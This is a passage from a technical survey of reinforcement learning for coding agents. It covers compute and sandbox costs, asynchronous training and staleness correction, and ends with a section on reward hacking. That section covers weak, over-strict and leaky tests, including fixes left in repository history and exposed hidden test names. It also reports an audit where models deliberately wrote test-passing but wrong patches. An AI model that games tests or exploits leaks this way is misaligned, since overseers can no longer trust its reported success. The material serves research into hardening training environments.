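Adding GPUs leaves each one with fewer sessions to serve, but doesn't make each session run much faster. In each round, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory once to generate one token for every session, whether it is serving 40 sessions or 10. With 10 sessions, a round takes slightly less time but produces only a quarter as many tokens.

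They also estimated that with unlimited GPUs and each copy of the model handling a single session, the rollout would still take 216 seconds, compared with 164 seconds for the weight update. The estimate is optimistic because it uses the average length of an attempt, and a batch would have to wait for the longest.

The imbalance also leaves the training GPUs idle. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, a complete cycle took 454 seconds. The training GPUs spent 278 seconds waiting for a batch and 176 computing the update, even though the system generated attempts and updated weights at the same time.

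### GPU-hours and money

DeepSWE's final run used 64 H100 GPUs for six days, or 9,216 GPU-hours. Cao and colleagues list a similar figure of 9,180 H100-hours for the same run. The run averaged about 43 minutes per update. It made about 200 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 102,400 attempts, so an attempt took roughly 5.4 minutes of GPU time. This estimate relies on rounded numbers of days and updates, and it includes time spent on the updates and all idle time.

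The run took 9,216 GPU-hours, and its price depends on the rental rate, which varies with the provider and the contract. At an illustrative rate of $2 per H100-hour, it would cost about $18,400, or 18 cents per attempt.

The table compares this with other runs. SA-SWE-32B is the agent that Cao and colleagues trained from the same starting model as DeepSWE.

| Run | Parameters | GPUs | Duration | GPU-hours | Attempts | GPU time per attempt |
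|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SWE-RL | 70 billion | 512 H100 | 32 hours | 16,384 | 819,200 | 1.2 minutes |
| DeepSWE | 32 billion | 64 H100 | 6 days | 9,216 | about 102,400 | 5.4 minutes |
| SA-SWE-32B | 32 billion | H100 | – | 4,601 | about 64,000 | 4.3 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues, 500 updates | 4 billion | 8 B200 | 70 hours | 559 | 138,624 | 15 seconds |
| Golubev and colleagues | 72 billion | 128 H200 | – | – | over 100,000 | – |

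In the original SWE-RL, the model wrote a single answer per attempt and ran no code. Each attempt took less than a quarter of the GPU time of one in DeepSWE, even though SWE-RL's model was more than twice as large. The exact ratio depends on many other differences, but full working sessions clearly take much more GPU time than single answers.

SA-SWE-32B took half as many GPU-hours to train as DeepSWE. Cao and colleagues credit a better search tool and software that keeps the GPUs busier. The run had about 37% fewer attempts, and each took about 20% less GPU time, so the smaller number of attempts explains more of the saving. The search tool probably helped reduce that number. When the agent had only a shell, it failed every attempt at as many as 50 of the 64 tasks in a batch, so it learned nothing from most of the computing. The run also had tight limits of 50 turns and 32,000 tokens, which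 reduced the GPU time per attempt regardless of the software.

Cao and colleagues don't say how long training took, but they measured GPU use on 16 H100s. If the whole run used that many, it took about 12 days, which is twice as long as DeepSWE's run, though it cost half as much. The agent's average attempt also grew from 18 turns to 25 during training, so an estimate based on the first few updates would be too low.

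The run by Liu and colleagues shows that a small team can do this kind of training on one machine. An attempt took only 15 seconds of GPU time, partly because the model is an eighth the size of DeepSWE's and the B200 is a newer chip, and partly because many attempts shared the eight GPUs at once. If the system ran its maximum of 252 simultaneous attempts throughout, the average attempt lasted 7.6 minutes from start to finish.

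More than half of the attempts generated during training probably never contributed to an update. The published recipe uses 128 attempts per update, or 64,000 over 500 updates, but the system generated 138,624. It discarded attempts from versions of the model that were too old and any group in which every attempt had the same score, though these took as much compute to generate as the attempts it used.

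Golubev and colleagues report their hardware but not how long they used it. Their 128 GPUs provide 3,072 GPU-hours per day, so three days would match the GPU-hours of the whole DeepSWE run. They ran over 100 iterations with between 1,000 and 3,000 attempts each, so the total number of attempts could be well above 100,000.

The largest developers train at a much greater scale. Liu and colleagues report that the training curves for Xiaomi's main MiMo-V2.6 model cover 30 updates, each with 1,568 tasks and 16 attempts per task. That makes about 750,000 attempts, over seven times as many as DeepSWE, with a model that has 32 times as many parameters. Cursor started Composer 2 from a model of similar size, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Cursor never trains on the same task twice, so a longer run needs more tasks as well as more GPUs.

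### When the sandboxes cost more than the GPUs

A sandbox needs only ordinary processors and memory, but a large run needs many sandboxes. Together AI used a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores, with about 200 cores and over 6 terabytes of fast local storage per machine. The cluster added machines when the existing ones had no room for more containers, and removed machines that stayed underused for about 20 minutes. Golubev and colleagues reserved half a core and 2 gigabytes of memory per agent, so running all 3,000 attempts of a first-stage iteration at once would have required 1,500 cores and about 6,000 gigabytes of memory.

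Liu and colleagues avoided this expense by running their sandboxes on the spare processors of the GPU machine. They reserved only a quarter of a core for each sandbox but let it use up to four when others were idle. They also calculated what the same 252 sandboxes would cost elsewhere for 70 hours, using list prices from September 2026:

| Arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Spare capacity on the GPU machine | almost nothing extra |
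| Eight rented Amazon servers, shared by all the sandboxes | $1,709 |
| Cheapest commercial sandbox service | $3,524 |
| Most expensive commercial sandbox service | $14,718 |

The run used 559 GPU-hours, so the Amazon servers would cost more than the GPUs if a B200 rented for less than about $3.06 an hour. The most expensive sandbox service would cost more than the GPUs at any rate below $26 an hour. Sandboxes for a small model could therefore cost more than running the model if they are rented carelessly.

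The commercial prices are for sandboxes that each keep four processor cores (or the equivalent) and 16 gigabytes of memory for the whole period. Several services charge less for paused sandboxes, and a sandbox is mostly idle while the model is writing. A team that paused its sandboxes between commands could pay much less, but resuming them might add another delay to every turn.

### What imitation costs

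Supervised fine-tuning is much cheaper than reinforcement learning once the example sessions exist. The sessions are already written, so the GPU can process all the tokens in each one in parallel, and training needs no sandboxes and doesn't wait for slow sessions to finish. SWE-agent-LM, one of the imitation-trained agents from the bug-repair section, learned from 5,016 sessions by Claude Sonnet 3.7.

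Liu and colleagues' training software processed about 29,000 tokens a second on two B200s. At that speed, one pass through 5,000 sessions of 40,000 tokens would take roughly two hours, or 4 GPU-hours, compared with 559 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on a model of the same size. Several passes or a larger model would take longer, but the increase would be small compared with that gap.

The estimate excludes the cost of producing the sessions. To collect their fine-tuning examples, Golubev and colleagues needed about 72,500 attempts, roughly 70% as many as in DeepSWE's whole reinforcement learning run.

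More attempts succeed with a stronger teacher, but its tokens and the sandboxes still cost money. The sessions only have to be generated once, though, and other teams can then train new models on them. A group that downloads a public collection pays only for the few GPU-hours of training. In reinforcement learning, each new model has to generate its own attempts.

### The costs that rarely appear

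Published totals usually cover only the successful run. DeepSWE's total leaves out Together AI's four failed runs on imitation-trained models, which lasted 100 iterations each. If those iterations were as large as the final run's, the four runs together took about 18,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as the final run. The developers don't give the cost of these runs, of their trials with other training tasks, or of a version of the model that didn't reason before acting.

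Choosing the settings also takes many runs. Liu and colleagues tested most alternatives by training for about 500 updates. Six runs like the one in the table would use about 3,400 GPU-hours.

Evaluation can require about three-quarters as many attempts as training. In their run on unchanged R2E-Gym tasks, Liu and colleagues tested the model on 483 issues every 20 updates, with four attempts per issue. Over 800 updates, this comes to about 77,000 attempts, compared with about 102,000 for training. They ran these evaluations separately, so a figure for training time alone would leave them out.

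Sandbox failures also add to the cost of training. They ended only 0.13% of attempts in the 500-update run, but 7.7% in a test of different prompts and tools. Liu and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from their records.

Papers also usually omit the cost of building the environments, though *SWE-rebench V2* reports both its model calls and its machine time. Checking for unreliable tests alone took Golubev and colleagues over 360,000 test runs for the tasks they kept. Liu and colleagues' sandbox prices exclude container building, separately billed storage, network traffic and engineers' time. For a small project, engineers' time could well be the largest of these costs, since it may take months of work to make a 70-hour run on one machine stable.

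## How can the waiting be cut, and what is lost?

The safest way to shorten training is to make the same attempts with the same model, but do the work in a better order. Other methods drop slow attempts or train the model on attempts from an older version of itself. These can save more time, but they change what the model learns from.

### Letting each agent work at its own pace

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods in *Part II* using ROLL Flash, Alibaba's training software. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on R2E-Gym tasks, with up to 50 turns per attempt. In simpler software, the model writes a command for every agent in the batch, then all of them wait for the slowest command to finish. ROLL Flash removes this wait by having the model write one agent's next command while another agent's tests run. This change alone cut the training run from 10.22 to 8.32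 hours. It shouldn't affect accuracy, because every attempt still comes from the current model.

The benefit depends on how much the commands vary in duration. In a simulation with 512 attempts and commands that averaged 10 seconds, the speed-up was 1.16 times when the standard deviation was 1 second and 2.46 times when it was 10 seconds.

Starting long attempts early can also reduce waiting. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) runs one attempt from each group ahead of the others and uses its length to estimate how long the others will be, so that groups expected to be long can start first. It also splits attempts into chunks and moves them between machines without reprocessing their text. Together these changes raised throughput by 27% to 56% on three workloads, which involved mathematics or images but no coding agents. The estimates may be less accurate for coding agents, because the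 evidence is mixed on whether attempts at the same repository task take similar amounts of time.

Pacemaker, the software from Qu and colleagues, gives priority to groups that are nearly complete. Suppose each unfinished attempt has a 70% chance of finishing in the next few minutes. If a group has one attempt left, finishing it makes the group ready for training. If five are left, finishing one helps only if the other four also finish, and the probability of that is $0.7^4 = 0.24$. Pacemaker therefore serves the first group sooner and keeps its cached text in GPU memory for longer.

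### Drafting tokens ahead

Speculative decoding saves time because a model reads tokens much faster than it writes them. A method that uses little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass and keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. The acceptance rule leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, so training still uses the current model's own attempts.

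A small draft model usually makes the guesses, but it becomes outdated as reinforcement learning changes the main model. Seer instead takes its guesses from the other attempts in the group. In a test on 20 groups, the model advanced 1.70 tokens per pass when the guesses came only from the attempt's own earlier text, 2.04 when they could also come from one other attempt, and 2.53 with fifteen others. The last attempts to finish benefit most because most of the group's text is available by then.

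Adding drafting to the scheduling changes raised throughput from 1.27 to 1.53 times the baseline for Kimi K2, and from 1.56 to 2.04 times for a 72-billion-parameter vision model. Drafting spends extra computation on guesses that the model rejects, so Qin and colleagues shorten the drafts when the GPUs are busy. Drafting might work well for coding agents, which often quote the same files and run similar commands across attempts at one task, but it can't make the test suite run faster.

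### Starting more attempts than the update needs

In a second experiment, ROLL Flash started 153 attempts for each batch of 128 and stopped when enough had finished to fill the batch. This cut the run from 8.32 to 7.66 hours. Starting extra attempts protects the batch against crashed sandboxes as well as slow ones, but the surplus attempts still use computing power.

Keeping only the first attempts to finish can also bias the training data. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at the page-counting bug. Three try an empty search, which takes a few extra turns, and pass. The other seven submit early and fail. If training keeps the first eight to finish, it gets seven failures and one pass. The success rate appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%, and two of the three examples of careful testing are lost.

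*DARTS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately selects attempts by length. It makes extra attempts at each task and trains mostly on the shortest, plus a few of the longest that finished properly. The paper found that many long answers to mathematics problems were wordy or stuck in a loop, but that correct answers to harder problems tended to be longer, so it keeps a few long attempts to preserve that reasoning. Training ran up to 1.77 times as fast with no loss of accuracy, but only mathematics was tested. A coding agent's attempt may be longer because it ran another test, so the same selection could discourage checking.

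### Deferring or resuming the long attempts

A system can move slow attempts to a later batch instead of discarding them. One method, tail batching, starts more tasks than it needs, stops the unfinished ones once enough have finished, and restarts them later in a separate batch. Every attempt still comes entirely from the current model, but the work done before the stop is lost. Qu and colleagues consider this too wasteful for coding agents, which may have spent many turns editing files and running commands in a sandbox.

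Another method, partial rollout, pauses unfinished attempts and continues them after the next weight update. This keeps the work already done if the system also preserves the sandbox. An attempt may then begin with one version of the model and end with another. Qin and colleagues tested a version of partial rollout that started twice as many attempts as it needed. Its batches contained noticeably fewer long outputs than those in ordinary training. Seer's throughput was still 43% higher than partial rollout's, partly because partial rollout's extra attempts competed for GPU memory.

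### Generating and training at the same time

Fully asynchronous training removes the fixed batches. Some GPUs generate attempts continuously, starting a new one as soon as an old one finishes, while others update the weights whenever enough groups are ready. In ROLL Flash, this shortened the original 10.22-hour run to 6.09 hours, and to 5.65 hours when the system also started surplus attempts.

Lu and colleagues derive an upper bound that helps explain the gain. Let $A$ be the time per update if the work were spread evenly over all the GPUs, $L$ the duration of the longest attempt, and $\alpha$ the number of updates by which an attempt may lag behind. With the best division of GPUs between the two jobs,

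$$T_{\text{sync}} \le A + L, \qquad T_{\text{async}} \le A + \frac{L}{\alpha + 1}.$$

If $A$ is 30 minutes and $L$ is 60, the bound is 90 minutes for synchronous training, 60 for a lag of one update, 50 for a lag of two and 37 for a lag of eight. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few updates of lag. In one of their mathematics setups, a lag of one raised throughput by 28% and a lag of two raised it by 64%, but longer lags gave no further improvement.

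In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared synchronous and asynchronous training of coding agents, allowing a lag of one update. In 7.5 hours, synchronous training completed three updates and asynchronous training seven. The synchronous run used slower training GPUs. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that each update takes 1.9 hours with synchronous training and 1.0 hours with asynchronous training.

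Generating more attempts in advance eventually becomes counterproductive. When Qu and colleagues allowed two batches to be in progress at once instead of one, the time to generate a batch fell from 591 to 501 seconds. With four, it rose to 512 seconds because attempts for later batches were taking memory from the current one.

When new weights arrive, the system can either let each session finish with the old model or replace the weights mid-session. Cursor replaces them mid-session for Composer 2, so the later turns of a long session come from a more recent model. Sending a trillion-parameter model to every machine after each update could take a long time, so Cursor sends only the changes, which compress to a few gigabytes, and clusters in the United States and Europe each reconstruct the full weights.

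Cursor also runs training, text generation, sandboxes and evaluation as separate services, so that one slow or broken part doesn't stop the others. The sandbox service can start more than 500 virtual machines a second in each cluster. It can also save a machine's files and memory, so a coding session can survive a failure elsewhere. During the run, some of these services went down completely without stopping the training job.

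### Moving GPUs between the two jobs

Training GPUs can still be idle under asynchronous training. In Du and colleagues' LEGO-RL experiments, they spent 41% of the time waiting for attempts with one harness and 66% with another. A fixed division of GPUs can't adapt when sessions get longer, as they often do during training.

QwenGyre, the software that Alibaba used to train Qwen 3.8, moves groups of GPUs between the two jobs. A group switches to training once the remaining GPUs can serve all the unfinished sessions. Its model requests go to other machines, while the harnesses and sandboxes continue undisturbed. Wang and colleagues compared this with two simpler arrangements at the same average staleness, meaning the number of weight updates between the version of the model behind an attempt and the version being trained on it. They used the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and its sessions often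 lasted over four hours:

| Arrangement | Time for 48 updates |
|---|---|
| Fixed groups of GPUs for generation and training | 135 hours |
| All GPUs alternate between the two jobs | 91 hours |
| QwenGyre moves GPUs as needed | 75 hours |

The training scores were similar in all three runs. Asynchronous training with a fixed division of GPUs was the slowest, so running both jobs at once doesn't always save time. When sessions last for hours, GPUs reserved for training can spend most of that time idle.

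Pacemaker also moves GPUs, but first predicts whether training on the groups that are ready will take long enough to cover the wait for the rest. It can start training before the batch is complete without changing the result, because it sums the gradients from both parts before updating any weights. On software tasks, it was 1.84 times as fast as a synchronous system, 1.66 times as fast as an asynchronous one with a fixed division, and 1.30 times as fast as Qu and colleagues' own reconstruction of QwenGyre. These runs used fairly short sessions, averaging about 8,000 tokens, so the gains could differ for longer ones.

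### Correcting for stale attempts

An attempt from an older model reflects how that model tended to behave, which may differ from how the current model behaves. Training corrects for this by weighting each choice by the same probability ratio that GRPO uses, which is the current model's probability of making that choice divided by the older model's.

Suppose an old version of the model tries an empty search in 25% of its attempts at the page bug and submits early in the other 75%. Two updates later, the current version tries the search half the time. Training receives 100 attempts from the old version:

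| Choice | Old model | Current model | Ratio | Attempts | Attempts × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries an empty search and passes | 25% | 50% | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Submits early and fails | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | 75 | 50 |

The weighted counts match what the current model would do. Without the weights, training would underestimate its success rate by half.

This works well for one choice but not for a long session, because the ratio for a whole session is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 20,000 tokens has become just 0.05% more likely, the product is $1.0005^{20{,}000}$, or about 22,000, and that one session would dominate the update. Most methods therefore use a separate ratio for each token and limit or ignore the large ones. LEGO-RL instead takes the geometric mean over the session, which here would be 1.0005. Both approaches make the updates more stable but the correction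 less exact, so developers also limit staleness.

A moderate limit seems to do little harm. Liu and colleagues trained otherwise similar agents with limits of four and eight updates, and their average scores on SWE-bench Verified were 53.8% and 53.2%, a difference within the noise. In similar runs, raising the limit only increased the average staleness from 2.3 to 2.4 updates, because few attempts came near the limit. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can learn equally well from attempts that are mostly eight updates old.

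### When the generating and training software disagree

The correction requires the actual probability with which each token was chosen. Nebius lost this when its new text-generation software began to exclude unlikely tokens. Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the software excludes the third. It then chooses the first two with probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06, so a record of 0.90 for the first is wrong. More seriously, the third token never appears in the data, and the correction can give more weight to a rare token only if it appears there.

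Even without a filter, the program that generates text and the one that trains the model can give the same token slightly different probabilities with identical weights, because they round numbers and order calculations differently. Synchronous training has this problem too. Lu and colleagues record the generating program's probability, use it in the ratio, and cap the ratio at a value such as 5.

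Rounding matters more in a mixture-of-experts model such as Composer 2, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. A tiny difference can change which experts the model uses, which can greatly change the probability. Cursor therefore records the experts used to generate each token and makes the training software use the same ones. If a recorded expert is implausible by the training software's own calculation, Cursor replaces it with one that the training software would have used.

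LEGO-RL does the same. Du and colleagues found that this raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from 0.9946 to 0.9993 and reduced the average difference in log-probability from 0.0062 to 0.0025. Assigning the recorded experts to the wrong tokens made the agreement worse.

Number formats can cause similar trouble. To make generation fast, Composer 2 stores some numbers in four bits, and the training software must do the same when it calculates probabilities. The standard format uses one scaling factor for a whole block of tokens, so the result for one token depends on the others. Training diverged with this format, and Cursor switched to a separate factor for each token. A fast approximation for division in the same calculation also made training diverge, but only after about a hundred updates, so a short trial would not have revealed the problem.

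The harness can also cause a mismatch, because it may shorten or reformat the conversation between turns. If the training software reconstructs the session from the final record, it may calculate probabilities for text that the model never received. LEGO-RL saves the exact tokens at every model request and leaves a section out of training if it can't match the history reliably.

### A stress test with 160 tasks

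Many of these faults don't prevent early progress, so Liu and colleagues designed a much longer test. In this test, mentioned earlier, they repeatedly trained a small model on 160 R2E-Gym tasks that it could already sometimes solve. Each update used 32 tasks with five attempts at each. The test checks whether training works at all, not whether the skill generalises.

They began with public recipes from two training frameworks, SkyRL and Prime-RL. Then they developed their own asynchronous version, built on Prime-RL, one repair at a time:

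| Training method | Success rate on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| SkyRL, synchronous | Rises to about 70%, then becomes unstable |
| Prime-RL, asynchronous | Rises to about 70%, then collapses by pass 11 |
| Reward only for sessions that end properly | Reaches 74.5%, then starts to collapse at pass 42 |
| Also check the model's raw output | Holds around 80%, with a peak of 87.3% |
| Also repair the training system | 93.0% over passes 100–150 and 95.8% over passes 200–230 |

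In SkyRL's worst drop, its success rate fell to 36.2% as the share of attempts that submitted a patch fell from 96% to 61%. It recovered within two updates.

The first repair dealt with sessions in which the harness had helped the model recover from a mistake. Under the Prime-RL recipe, the model could write an invalid command, read a hint, recover and still earn the full reward. The repaired version ends the session immediately with a reward of 0 if the model uses an invalid format, repeats a command or exhausts a limit. It also requires an explicit submission.

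This missed the errors that the software silently corrected before the check. The researchers wrote 13 malformed commands and ran them through four public training frameworks. Each framework executed most of those that applied to it. One command contained both `ls`, which lists files, and `rm -rf build`, which deletes a folder. The three frameworks that use this command format ignored `ls` and ran the deletion. The repaired reward still accepted 6 of the 13 commands, while checking the raw output rejected them all.

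The last step combined three repairs to the system. The first made the two programs' calculations agree more closely. The model updates an internal state with every token, and the generating program was rounding this state to 16 bits each time. Keeping it and a few related numbers at 32 bits, together with other changes, cut the measured mismatch by about 60% without slowing generation.

The second repair discards the cached results for earlier text after each weight update and has the new model reread the session. Otherwise, the new weights would continue from results that the old weights had calculated. A cache ten updates old changed the model's next-token probabilities 5.7 times as much as ordinary rounding did.

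The third repair changed which engine handles each attempt. As the previous section described, one engine had become badly overloaded. Its slow attempts held up their groups, and the system discarded groups that were more than four updates old. The new version sends each group to the engine with the fewest attempts in progress and limits how many an engine can process at once. The researchers resumed one run from update 200 with this change:

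| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stale attempts discarded per update | 27 | 0.8 |
| Average staleness | 3.1 updates | 2.0 updates |
| Time waiting for a batch | 18.8 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Total time per update | 22 minutes | 11.6 minutes |

In asynchronous training, faster generation saves time, gives the model fresher data, and reduces the number of long attempts the system discards.

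The Prime-RL recipe and the first repaired reward both still collapsed when the researchers repeated them with all three system repairs in place, so the repairs were not enough by themselves. The test doesn't show how much each repair contributed to the rise from about 80% to 95.8%, because the researchers added them together.

They also use a simple model to argue that the test matters for ordinary training. If the agent learns unsolved tasks at a rate $g$ and loses solved ones at a rate $d$, the share it can solve, $q$, changes by

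$$\frac{dq}{du} = g(1-q) - dq$$

per update $u$, and settles at $g/(g+d)$. A plateau of 80% means that the agent loses tasks at a quarter of the rate at which it learns them. At 95.8%, the rate of loss is about 1/23 of the rate of learning. More data wouldn't remove the plateau as long as these rates stayed the same. Real rates probably change during training, but the model explains how a method can learn quickly at first and still have a low ceiling.

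### Doing without groups or containers

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training with only one attempt at each task, so that no finished attempt has to wait for the rest of its group. But a single attempt has no group average to serve as its baseline.

Suppose the baseline is simply the average success rate over all tasks, $b$. For a task that the model solves with probability $p$, the average squared advantage is

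$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2.$$

If the baseline $b$ is 0.5 and the model solves an easy task 95% of the time, the mean squared difference between reward and baseline is 0.25, compared with 0.0475 when the baseline equals the task's success rate. Updates using 0.5 would be right on average but much noisier. A second network that predicts each task's success rate, as in PPO, could reduce the noise but would need extra compute.

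Replacing the tests with a model that judges patches saves little time on average. In 3,699 LEGO-RL attempts, Du and colleagues found that running the final tests took 3.9% of the average duration, while the agent's own work took 91.3% and preparing the sandbox took 2.3%. Slow tests can still delay a synchronous batch, since one attempt in a hundred needed more than 15 minutes for the final tests.

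The main benefit of such a judge is that it can grade tasks without usable tests. Its effect on accuracy is hard to isolate. *Dockerless* (2026) uses a verifier that needs no runnable environment. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, its 9-billion-parameter agent scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 35.2% on the first release of SWE-Bench Pro. Their own agent, trained with tests from the same starting model, scored 65.7% and 39.6%. The harnesses and training tasks differed, so the gap may not come from the verifier. The SWE-RM experiment described earlier held more of these factors constant, and there too a reward without tests gave weaker results in the end.

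### Synchronous or asynchronous?

Qin and colleagues argue for synchronous training because it follows the assumptions of the learning method and makes results easier to reproduce and debug. They warn that asynchronous systems can fill their early batches with short attempts, which finish first. Golubev and colleagues accepted long waits at Nebius for a similar reason.

Accuracy is a weaker argument for synchronous training. Lu and colleagues found little difference between synchronous training and staleness limits of two and eight updates, but they tested this on mathematics. For coding agents, Liu and colleagues' comparison of staleness limits and the similar training scores in the QwenGyre runs are encouraging, but neither compares stale training with synchronous training. Synchronous training can also be unstable. In the stress test, SkyRL's success rate dropped sharply even though all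 its attempts came from the current model.

For long coding sessions, asynchronous training that lets data be at most a few updates old therefore looks like the better default. It roughly halved the time per update in LEGO-RL, and Liu and colleagues and Cursor both trained strong agents with it. It needs more careful engineering, because a slow engine or a rounding error can affect what the model learns. A team without that engineering could start with synchronous training and overlap the agents' commands, which saved nearly a fifth of the time in ROLL Flash without making any data stale.

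## When does passing the tests reward the wrong behaviour?

An agent that passes the tests earns the same reward whether it fixed the bug or found a way around the tests. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the work it should measure. Three kinds of fault can lead to rewarding the wrong behaviour. Weak tests accept a patch that doesn't solve the issue. Over-strict tests reject correct work because they require something the issue never mentions. A leaky environment lets the agent look up the answer or influence the program that grades its work.

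Suppose the page-counting task had only one test:

```python
def test_exact_multiple():
    assert page_count(20, 10) == 2
```

The patch `total // per_page` passes the tests and scores 1, but a search with 21 results now loses its last page. Training would make this mistake more likely.

Now suppose the task has all its original tests, but the developer also added an error message for a page size of zero and a test for its wording:

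```python
def test_zero_page_size():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="page size must be positive"):
        page_count(20, 0)
```

The user's issue doesn't mention page sizes of zero. An agent that submits the correct `max(1, ...)` fix scores 0, because dividing by zero in Python raises a different error from the one the tests expect.

Leaks can occur even when the tests are perfect. The developers' fix may still be in the repository's history or on a public website, and the agent may have access to files that affect the score. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training groups of agents together, reports leaks in two widely used task collections. SWE-rebench V2's feedback included the names of hidden tests, and SWE-Gym's repositories still had the fix in their history.

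### What the usual checks miss

The usual fail-to-pass check runs the tests on only the old code and the gold patch, so it can't show how they treat any other patch. Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 tasks that had passed this check. They gave a language model the issue, the gold patch, the tests and a shell. The model wrote plausible but wrong patches from the issue alone, and correct patches that differed from the gold patch. It then scored both with the same grader that training uses.

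On 5,351 tasks, a plausible wrong patch earned the full reward. The results varied between collections:

| Verdict | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests accept a plausible wrong patch | 28.1% | 21.8% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a correct patch | 8.0% | 23.1% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Tests check something other than the issue | 0.8% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Usable, in some cases with a rewritten issue | 59.3% | 33.5% | 40.3% | 42.0% |

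The remaining tasks mostly had a gold patch that didn't fully fix the issue.

The tests for one task from Pillow, an image library, are too weak. The task is to fix an error that occurs when inverting a black-and-white image. The reward depends on a single test, which calls the inversion function but doesn't check its result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged scored 1. Tests can also be too strict. In a task from a Microsoft Azure program, the help text left out one option. A patch that added the option to the printed text fixed the problem but scored 0, because the test required the function to return the text, as the gold patch does, instead of printing it.

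Sometimes the problem is instead that the issue omits behaviour the tests check. A user of cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, asked that it not delete existing files when an add-on script fails. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests check that the files also survive a different kind of failure. A user would reasonably want this too, so the model added it to the issue. When a test required a particular implementation, the model left that requirement out, because adding it would turn a request to fix a bug into a request to copy the developers' code.

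Scale-SWE has the most weak tests, even though a model wrote its issues to match the tests. Writing an issue from the tests helps it mention everything they check, but it may still include requirements that they don't check.

The model labelled which patches were wrong, and some of those labels may be mistaken. When the researchers later used it to strengthen the weak tests, it classified 281 of the 5,351 sets as not weak after all. But it may also have missed wrong patches that other tests would accept.

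### Why stronger tests teach more

Liu and colleagues ran two controlled experiments with their 4-billion-parameter model to test whether these faults harm training. The first is the comparison from the bug-repair section, in which curated tasks gave better results than mostly rejected ones. By update 250, the agent had also mastered 35.3% of the curated tasks, compared with 23.8% of the others. However, the two sets contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. The curated tasks had also been filtered and had their issues rewritten, and the experiment doesn't show which helped more.

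The second experiment kept the tasks the same and changed only the tests. The language model tried to strengthen the tests of all 5,351 weak tasks. The new tests still had to separate the old code from the gold patch, and each added requirement had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. This worked for 4,909 tasks, of which 4,889 were usable for training. The researchers then trained one agent with the original tests and another with the stronger ones:

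| Measure | Original tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.5% at best by update 350 | 59.1% at update 200 |
| Training tasks mastered by update 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

The agent with stronger tests mastered fewer tasks but became better at fixing new bugs. This makes sense because a task counts as mastered when all eight attempts pass, and weak tests let some wrong attempts pass. Suppose five of eight attempts are correct and three are partial fixes that weak tests accept. All eight score 1, so the model learns nothing from the group, and training retires the task. With stronger tests, the partial fixes score 0 and get an advantage of -0.625, the correct attempts get +0.375, and the task stays in use.

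Weak tests can also push the model in the wrong direction. Suppose two attempts are correct, three are partial fixes and three fail completely:

| Attempts | Advantage with weak tests | Advantage with stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct fixes | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| Three partial fixes | +0.375 | -0.25 |
| Three complete failures | -0.625 | -0.25 |

The stronger tests make the partial fixes less likely instead of more likely, and give the correct fixes twice as large a push.

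The 12-point difference in mastery only roughly indicates how many successes were false, because the two agents learned different behaviour during training. There was also only one training run with each set of tests. Still, the agent trained with stronger tests scored higher at every matched checkpoint, and at update 200 it was 3.6 points above the other agent's best score, which is more than the roughly two points by which repeated runs can differ.

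The 9-billion-parameter agent that reached 65.7% trained on both the curated and the strengthened tasks. An earlier version trained without the strengthened tasks peaked at 63.8%, but the two versions also differed in two other training settings.

A preregistered experiment on much smaller problems found almost no benefit from stronger tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python exercises. One version used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about a hundred generated tests. After 400 updates with five random seeds, the version with more tests was only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new problems, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on its lead. Two other small models gave similar results.

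The original tests still rewarded many bad programs. Zhang reviewed every rewarded program that failed the larger set of tests, and about 48% contained real bugs. But the share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have preserved existing errors without teaching the model to look for weak tests.

The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues used only tasks they had already identified as weak, whereas Zhang used an ordinary mixture. Repository work also gives an agent more ways to write a partial fix, and during training Liu and colleagues retired tasks after a false success. Stronger tests therefore look worthwhile for coding agents, but a team shouldn't expect to gain several points by improving tests that are already mostly sound.

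### How many passing patches are actually wrong?

A test that could accept a wrong patch does little harm if agents rarely write one. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured both whether tests could accept wrong patches and whether agents wrote them. In the first part of the audit, Claude models tried to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issues. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the gold patch for each task on the same inputs and compared the results.

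| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the gold patch | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends heavily on the attacker, so a set of tests has no single rate. The last column is stricter, because a patch can differ from the gold patch in ways the issue allows. The attacker saw the fail-to-pass tests, which an agent normally doesn't see during training. The 49 tasks come from only two projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

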